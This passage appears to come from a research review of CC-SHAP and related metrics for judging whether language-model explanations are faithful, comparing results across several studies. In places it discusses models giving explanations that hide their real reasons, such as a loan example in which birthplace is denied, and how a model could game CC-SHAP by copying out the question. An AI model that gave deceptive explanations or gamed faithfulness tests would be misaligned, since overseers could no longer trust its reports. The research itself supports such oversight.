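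But with only 100 questions, a correlation of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. A correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Nine of the 55 correlations do: four on disambiguation QA, two each on causal judgement and logical deduction, and one on ComVE. None do on e-SNLI, where they range from −0.06 to 0.12. Two others are negative and about as strong, at −0.20 for the chat version of Falcon 40B on causal judgement and −0.23 for the base LLaMA 2 13B on logical deduction.

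CC-SHAP and Counterfactual Edits probably do agree somewhat, since chance alone would produce only one or two significant positive correlations out of 55. But the agreement is weak, with an average correlation of about 0.07. The strongest correlation is 0.42, for the chat version of LLaMA 2 13B on disambiguation QA, and even there passing or failing the test accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in CC-SHAP. Parcalabescu and Frank call the correlation substantial on all five datasets, which is wrong for e-SNLI. Stronger agreement still wouldn't have shown much about faithfulness, since they argue that Counterfactual Edits doesn't measure it either.

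### Is CC-SHAP robust or insensitive?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can explain the same answer differently each time. To measure the effect, Parcalabescu and Frank ran all the tests three times on the 100 ComVE questions with seven of the models. The pass rates of the earlier tests varied considerably between runs, but the CC-SHAP averages hardly changed. They attribute this to the input contributions, which stayed almost the same even when the models generated different text.

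They regard this as robustness. It is useful for comparing models, because a single run gives a reliable average, but it could be a weakness when judging an individual explanation. If a model gives different reasons for its answer in two runs and the input contributions are almost equal, CC-SHAP can't tell which explanation is more faithful. Admoni and colleagues' later results raise the same concern, since the explanations they sampled for each question had almost the same cosine similarity.

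How serious this is depends on how much the explanations differed in content, which the stability results don't show. If the models only reworded the same reasons, the scores should stay the same. The results are also averages over 100 questions, so larger changes in individual scores could have cancelled out.

Parcalabescu and Frank also looked at what happens when the question changes. They gave five models the question about where books can be read, then inserted the word "outside" after "Where". *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency* gives the answers and the scores of the post-hoc explanations:

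| Model | Original question | With "outside" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B chat | Shelf, −0.20 | Backpack, −0.16 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Shelf, −0.21 | Shelf, −0.09 |
| Mistral 7B chat | Shelf, 0.15 | Shelf, 0.00 |
| Falcon 7B chat | Table, 0.03 | Table, 0.14 |
| GPT-2 | Shelf, −0.13 | Shelf, −0.13 |

Only the chat version of LLaMA 2 13B changed its answer. It explained that people can carry books in a backpack and read them anywhere outside, such as in a park or on a bus. This explanation passes Counterfactual Edits because it mentions the inserted word, and it gives a sensible reason for the new answer. But its CC-SHAP score is still negative and barely higher than before the edit.

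Parcalabescu and Frank found that, for every model except GPT-2, the insertion changed the contributions to the explanation much more than those to the answer. They conclude that researchers should pay more attention to explanations than they did in the earlier tests. But the contributions to LLaMA's answer stayed similar even though the answer changed from the shelf to the backpack. If these contributions don't show why the model switched, comparing them with the explanation's contributions can't show whether the explanation gives the real reason.

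Falcon's two explanations differ by only one word. The first says it is "more convenient" to read books on a table or in a backpack, and the second says "more comfortable". Neither mentions "outside", yet the score rose by 0.11. That increase is as large as some of the gaps between base and chat models, so a single score should be interpreted carefully.

### Models that take images

In their follow-up study, published at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to four models that take images as well as text, each with 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of open-ended questions about pictures and several multiple-choice tasks, most from the VALSE benchmark, in which the model picks the correct caption. They again tested 100 examples from each.

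They also measured how much the image contributed compared with the text. They divided each image into patches, roughly as many as there were text tokens, and added up the absolute contributions of the patches and of the tokens. The table shows the image's share of the total on VQA, one of the open-ended sets, along with the CC-SHAP scores for post-hoc explanations:

| Model | Image share, answer | Image share, explanation | CC-SHAP, VQA | CC-SHAP, average on captions |
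|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

All four models relied mainly on the text, but the image influenced their explanations more than their answers. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would rely little on the image when answering, then rely on it more to explain a decision it has already made. If the answer came from the wording of the question, an explanation based on the image would misrepresent how the model reached it. But an explanation that describes a scene has to use the image more than a short answer does, so the difference alone doesn't show that the explanation is false.

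They suggest that this shift towards the image partly explains the negative CC-SHAP scores. The shift was smallest for mPLUG-Owl3, which had the highest scores, but the other models don't follow this pattern as closely. On VQA, BakLLaVA's image share rose by 24 points and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's by only 5, yet BakLLaVA scored higher.

Parcalabescu and Frank also conclude that most of the image models are less self-consistent than the text-only models. On the caption tasks, this holds when the image models are compared with chat models, most of which had positive averages in the earlier experiments. Base models such as Mistral averaged well below the image models. On the open-ended questions, mPLUG-Owl3 scored between 0.42 and 0.47, higher than any text-only model in the Comparative Consistency Bank. The text-only models were not tested on these questions, so it is unclear how much of the difference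 is due to the task.

The open-ended questions show a practical advantage of CC-SHAP, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. On these questions, the three models that took the older tests passed Early Answering, Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes almost 100 percent of the time and Paraphrasing 0 percent of the time. GPT-2 had the opposite results because its answers never changed. These models' free-form answers changed in wording almost every time, and any new wording counts as a new answer in the older tests. For example, when asked where a horse was, BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk". When the testers inserted the meaningless description "trial-and-error" before "horse", it answered "City intersection", which was also correct. Under Counterfactual Edits, this counted as a changed answer, and the explanation failed because it didn't mention the insertion.

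## How has CC-SHAP fared in later work?

Parcalabescu and Frank had no explanations whose faithfulness was known, so they could not test CC-SHAP against any. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set out to create such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* and used them to test CC-SHAP and six other metrics.

### Explanations of known faithfulness

When asked whether Paris is the capital of France, a language model normally answers yes. Zaman and Srivastava edit the model's knowledge to make two versions of it, one in which Berlin is the capital of France and one in which London is. Both versions should answer no, but for different reasons. For the Berlin version, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation, and the same sentence with London is an unfaithful one. If the researchers apply a good metric to the Berlin version, the Berlin explanation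 should get the higher score. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which this happens:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F(u) > F(v)\big]$$

Z is the set of pairs, u is the faithful explanation, v is the unfaithful one, and F is the metric's score. Each term in the sum is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher and 0 otherwise. Random scores on a continuous scale would give about 0.5.

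In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models simply by putting the false fact at the start of the prompt. They also supplied the explanations themselves, to make sure that each one mentioned the edited fact. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks. FactCheck has questions like the one about Paris. In Object Counting, a model might have to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture. Multi-hop questions require several facts, and Analogy questions ask the model to complete comparisons such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". These are CC-SHAP's diagnosticity scores in the preprint:

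| Task | Post-hoc, Qwen | Post-hoc, Gemma | Chain of thought, Qwen | Chain of thought, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Object Counting | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Multi-hop | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| Analogy | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.318 | 0.939 |

On the first three tasks, CC-SHAP did little better than chance. The extreme scores all come from Analogy, where the edits often failed. A model can complete the Paris analogy because Paris is the capital of France or just because it is a city there. The edits were meant to rule out the first reason by changing which city the model treats as the capital. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation in each pair the edited model gave a higher probability. It was the one they had labelled faithful nearly always on FactCheck, but less than half the time on Analogy. They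 suspect that the edits clashed with widely known facts. If the model still treated Paris as the capital, the labels may be wrong, so neither the high nor the low Analogy scores are good evidence of how well CC-SHAP works.

Changing Qwen's weights with an editing method called MEMIT gave similar results. Post-hoc diagnosticity was 0.541 on FactCheck and 0.580 on Object Counting, but only 0.130 on Analogy. When Qwen generated the explanations itself, the score ranged from 0.233 on Analogy to 0.575 on Multi-hop.

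CC-SHAP's design may explain why it did so poorly even where the edits worked. The explanations about Berlin and London differ in one word, which comes from the edit, not the question. CC-SHAP compares only the contributions of question tokens, and the same ones, such as "capital" and "France", probably drive both explanations. This fits Admoni and colleagues' finding that several explanations sampled for one answer had almost identical cosine scores. CC-SHAP might be better at detecting an explanation that neglects a decisive word in the question, but Zaman and Srivastava's pairs don't test that.

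CC-SHAP scored far higher than the other two post-hoc metrics. Counterfactual Edits scored 0.000 on every task, and simulatability, which checks whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, never exceeded 0.077. But this lead proves little, because the formula counts ties as failures. A yes-or-no test ties whenever both explanations pass or both fail, so tossing a coin for each explanation would score only 0.25. Counterfactual Edits is especially likely to tie here, since neither prepared explanation is likely to mention a randomly inserted word.

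Zaman and Srivastava also scored Lanham and colleagues' four corruption tests both as pass or fail and by how much the answer's probability changed. With Qwen on FactCheck, the Filler Tokens test had a diagnosticity of 0.008 when scored as pass or fail and 0.824 when scored by probability. They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic, but some of this difference must come from the rule about ties.

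The comparison is fairer for chains of thought, where all the metrics in the main results are continuous. No metric was best overall. On FactCheck, CC-SHAP scored 0.598 and Filler Tokens 0.280 with Gemma, but with Qwen CC-SHAP scored 0.559 and Filler Tokens 0.824. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, though the difference was statistically significant in only five. No metric, including CC-SHAP, was significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models.

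### Activation patching in place of SHAP

Some researchers doubt the Shapley values themselves, because SHAP estimates them from incomplete questions. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo et al., 2024) instead uses activation patching, which needs only complete questions.

They start with two versions of a question that differ in a few tokens and have different answers. They run the model on both, then rerun it on the altered version, replacing its internal values at one token and one layer (a stage of the network's computation) with those from the original version. If this makes the original answer much more probable, the values at that point matter to the answer. Repeating the step for every token and layer produces a grid of numbers for the answer, and the same procedure produces one for the explanation. The researchers call the cosine similarity of the two grids Causal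 Faithfulness.

This measure examines the model's internals, as Parcalabescu and Frank wanted, but it keeps CC-SHAP's premise that a faithful explanation draws on the input in the same way as the answer. It also requires a suitable altered version of each question, in which the replacements have as many tokens as the original words.

To support their objection to SHAP, Yeo and colleagues tested it and activation patching on the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They used pairs of statements from ComVE, one sensible and one against common sense, and counted how often each method gave the tokens that differed between the two more weight on average than the other tokens. With the sensible statements, SHAP did so only 12 percent of the time and activation patching nearly 95 percent. But the comparison favours patching, because the researchers changed only the differing tokens, so restoring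 the values there is likely to bring back the original answer.

They also ran CC-SHAP beside their own measure, on 100 questions from each of three tasks. The third task, CoS-E, consists of commonsense questions. The table shows the post-hoc scores for the chat models, with CC-SHAP first and Causal Faithfulness second:

| Gemma 2 chat model | CoS-E | e-SNLI | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.44 |
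| 9B | 0.89 / 0.39 | 0.91 / 0.41 | 0.91 / 0.40 |
| 27B | 0.15 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

The two measures gave different results for the largest model. When model size increased from 9 to 27 billion parameters, CC-SHAP fell on all three tasks, while Causal Faithfulness hardly changed on two and rose on ComVE. Instruction training also affected them differently. Causal Faithfulness was higher for the chat version than for the base version in all nine comparisons, but CC-SHAP was higher in only five.

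Most of these CC-SHAP scores are far above those in the original experiments, where no post-hoc average exceeded 0.26. The models and prompts were different, so the gap doesn't show that Gemma's explanations are more faithful. The base 2B model also scored high on ComVE, a task it could barely do. Yeo and colleagues had turned ComVE into a question with two possible answers, and the model was right 52 percent of the time. Its CC-SHAP score was 0.82, and its Causal Faithfulness was −0.06.

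### Scores for compressed models

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied how this affects explanations. They used CC-SHAP and Turpin and colleagues' biasing test to score chains of thought from six models. The scores for the uncompressed models show how much the two metrics can differ. In each cell, the percentage of explanations that passed the biasing test comes first and CC-SHAP second:

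| Model | e-SNLI | HealthFC | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90% / 0.84 | 93% / 0.77 | 87% / 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90% / 0.82 | 94% / 0.80 | 89% / 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% / 0.84 | 95% / 0.81 | 92% / 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% / 0.88 | 98% / 0.83 | 92% / 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% / 0.74 | 84% / 0.75 | 62% / 0.95 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% / 0.74 | 91% / 0.41 | 87% / 0.90 |

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, CC-SHAP and the biasing test rank the two smallest models in opposite orders. Qwen 7B passed the biasing test much more often than Llama 8B, but its CC-SHAP score was 0.04, compared with Llama's 0.95. It is hard to believe that two models of similar size differ so much in faithfulness on the same questions, especially when Qwen did better on the biasing test.

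Quantisation lowered CC-SHAP by 0.05 on average and the biasing test's pass rate by 3.4 percent. In some cases the two metrics moved in opposite directions. Quantising Qwen 14B to 4 bits with the GPTQ method cut its pass rate on e-SNLI from 90 to 42 percent but raised its CC-SHAP score from 0.82 to 0.90. The same happened on HealthFC. The quantised model may have become easier to sway with biased prompts, which CC-SHAP doesn't test. Quantising Llama 70B with another 4-bit method lowered its CC-SHAP score on e-SNLI from 0.74 to 0.28, but its pass rate fell by less than 4 points.

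Wang and colleagues' CC-SHAP scores don't support their conclusion that larger models preserve faithfulness better under quantisation. Averaged over tasks and compression methods, the score fell by about 0.17 for Llama 70B and 0.05 for Llama 8B. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 for the two larger Qwen models and barely changed for the two smaller ones.

Although the study dates from 2026, both model families are from 2024. Its CC-SHAP scores are therefore a poor guide to today's strongest models.

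### Google DeepMind's correlational tests

In 2024, Noah Siegel and colleagues introduced the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which refines Counterfactual Edits. They insert random words into many questions and measure how much each insertion shifts the model's probabilities for the possible answers. The CCT score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Parcalabescu and Frank noted that CCT, like CC-SHAP, uses probabilities and so avoids the need to judge whether two outputs mean the same thing.

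*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London, examined how much the probabilities contribute to CCT. It introduced phi-CCT, a version that records only whether the model's top answer changed. Across the paper's experiments, phi-CCT explained 92 percent of the variance in the original CCT, compared with 9 percent for the older Counterfactual Edits score, so the probabilities add little to this test.

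This doesn't settle the question for CC-SHAP, because the experiments use tasks with a fixed list of answers, where a change from "neutral" to "contradiction" is obvious. Probabilities are more useful for open-ended answers like those of the image models. Both versions of the CCT also still have the problem with explanations, since they look for the inserted word or a form of it in the text.

In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether a description implies that an older man is outdoors. In the description, he sweeps the ground while another person enters a building. Replacing "building" with "greyish building" changed the model's answer from 99.8 percent "neutral" to 93.8 percent "entailment". The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and did not mention "greyish".

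Insertions this influential are rare, and their rarity affects correlations. Suppose a model's explanations mention 80 percent of the words that change its answer and 20 percent of those that don't. If both kinds of word are equally common, phi-CCT is 0.60. If only one word changes the answer for every 100 that don't, phi-CCT drops to 0.15, although the model explains itself just as well. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another score, F-AUROC, which uses the two percentages, so it doesn't depend on how common each kind of word is. They ask the model for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and measure how well it can mention influential words without mentioning the others. The score runs from 0.5, no better than chance, to 1.

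They tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Larger models in a family had higher F-AUROC, and every faithfulness score they used rose with accuracy on the tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their decisions by editing the input so that their decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often.

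Neither result directly contradicts Parcalabescu and Frank, who found no size trend in CC-SHAP but said they couldn't rule one out. Siegel and colleagues tested far more models and inserted 20,000 words per dataset. They also measured a different property, and a larger model may get better at mentioning the words that change its answer without using the question more similarly when it answers and when it explains.

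Later results are mixed on whether CC-SHAP scores rise with model size. In Wang and colleagues' table, they do for Qwen, most steeply on ECQA, but Llama 70B doesn't score higher than Llama 8B on any task. In the chat versions, Gemma 27B scores lower than Gemma 9B. Zaman and Srivastava studied how model size affects diagnosticity, but left out CC-SHAP because it was too slow.

Even the clear trend in Siegel and colleagues' results comes from ordinary commonsense tasks, where an accurate model has no reason to hide how it decides. They warn that results from such tasks could overestimate faithfulness in cases where people would disapprove of the model's real reasons.

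### Could a model game CC-SHAP?

Siegel and colleagues also call a faithfulness test gameable to a given score if a model can reach that score when the words it mentions are statistically unrelated to the words that affect its answer. Counterfactual Edits is gameable to a perfect score, because a model that repeats its whole input will always mention the inserted word. They prove that CCT and phi-CCT are not gameable above 0, and that F-AUROC is not gameable above its minimum of 0.5.

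Their main experiments don't include CC-SHAP, and the definition doesn't directly apply because CC-SHAP doesn't use inserted words. But the effect of the same trick on CC-SHAP can be calculated for a hypothetical case. Suppose a model explains every answer by copying out the question, and each copied token depends only on the original token. All the question's tokens then contribute equally to the explanation. If three tokens contributed to the answer with ratios of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, CC-SHAP would be 0.94. If one token had a ratio of 0.81 and 19 others had 0.01 each, CC-SHAP would be 0.28.

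An explanation that merely copies the question would therefore score well whenever the answer drew fairly evenly on the whole question, even though it doesn't explain why the model chose that answer. Real copying would be less uniform, so the actual scores could differ. Still, the example suggests that an explanation can get a high CC-SHAP score without being informative.

### Testing what the explanation says

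In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) test the content of explanations more directly than CC-SHAP does. In slides on the work, they cite Parcalabescu and Frank's paper as an example of attribution tests, which compare scores for parts of the input, and object that such tests don't assess the text of the explanation.

Their own measure, self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff), tests whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. The model answers these inputs, and the researchers compare its answers with the original one. If the answers differ, the explanation left out information that matters to the answer.

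This could catch the false explanation in the earlier loan example, where a model refused a loan because of the applicant's birthplace but said birthplace played no part. If the model wrote new applications to fit that explanation, the applicants could have various birthplaces, and the model would probably approve some of them. SCSuff would then be low, even though CC-SHAP could be high.

The result depends on which alternative inputs the model writes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the model's output can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. They let the model generate the alternatives so that the test reflects the model's own beliefs about which inputs are likely. A model that generates a narrow range of loan applicants might give them all the same birthplace, and the false explanation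 would pass.

The explanations in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments were generally insufficient. They also found only a weak correlation between SCSuff and model size or accuracy, whereas Siegel and colleagues found clear trends in their study. An explanation can mention the words that changed an answer and still omit other information the answer depends on, so larger models could improve on F-AUROC without improving much on SCSuff.
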